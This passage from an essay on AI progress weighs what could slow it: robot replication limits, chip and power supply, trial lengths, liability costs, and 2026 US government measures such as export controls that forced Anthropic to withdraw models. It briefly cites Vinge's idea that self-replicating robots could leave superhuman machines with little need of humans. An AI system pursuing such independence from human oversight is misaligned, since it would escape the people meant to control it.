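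Robots could in principle remove the dependence on human workers. If robots and the factories that make them doubled in number every year, they would multiply about a thousandfold in ten years. Vinge thought superhuman machines might come to have little need of anyone else in this way. The first generation would still depend on human suppliers and builders, and every new site would need land, power and permission. A government could waive the need for permission in wartime or in a race with a rival, but physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to set, would remain.

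### What could slow them down

The need for chips and energy can delay both invention and its effects, because chip factories, large power stations and grid connections take years to build. So far the laboratories have progressed without a matching increase in hardware, since METR attributes little of Anthropic's acceleration to training compute. The effects may need much more hardware than the invention did, because one company can train a model but millions of firms need chips to run it all day. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which few employers could afford for ordinary staff.

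Physical experiments have their own minimum length. A better AI system can choose which drug to test and design the trial well, but it can't learn in a week whether patients are still healthy after five years. Simulation may replace some trials, but only after enough real ones have shown that it is reliable. These delays affect medicine, materials and machinery much more than software, so the effects of AI research would be uneven even if invention sped up everywhere.

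Liability slows the use of AI rather than invention. A hospital or engineering firm that acts on a machine's advice may have to pay for the damage if the advice is wrong, so it has a reason to check. At a success rate of 80 per cent, one task in five fails, and someone has to find out which. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, most of the time saved goes on supervision and repairs. That time should fall as reliability improves, and a firm that could insure against the remaining errors would need fewer human checkers.

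Governments can also slow AI down on purpose. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, as *Lawfare* recounted in October, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request.

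These measures were short compared with the lags in earlier sections. Thirty days is about a quarter of METR's doubling time, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. The measures also mainly restricted release. A company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it for its own research, so a long ban on release could widen the gap between what AI can do and what the public does with it. The ban would slow invention only indirectly, by reducing the company's revenue.

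To slow invention itself, a government would have to restrict training or the use of AI inside laboratories. OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes for a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. Their forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial slowdown.
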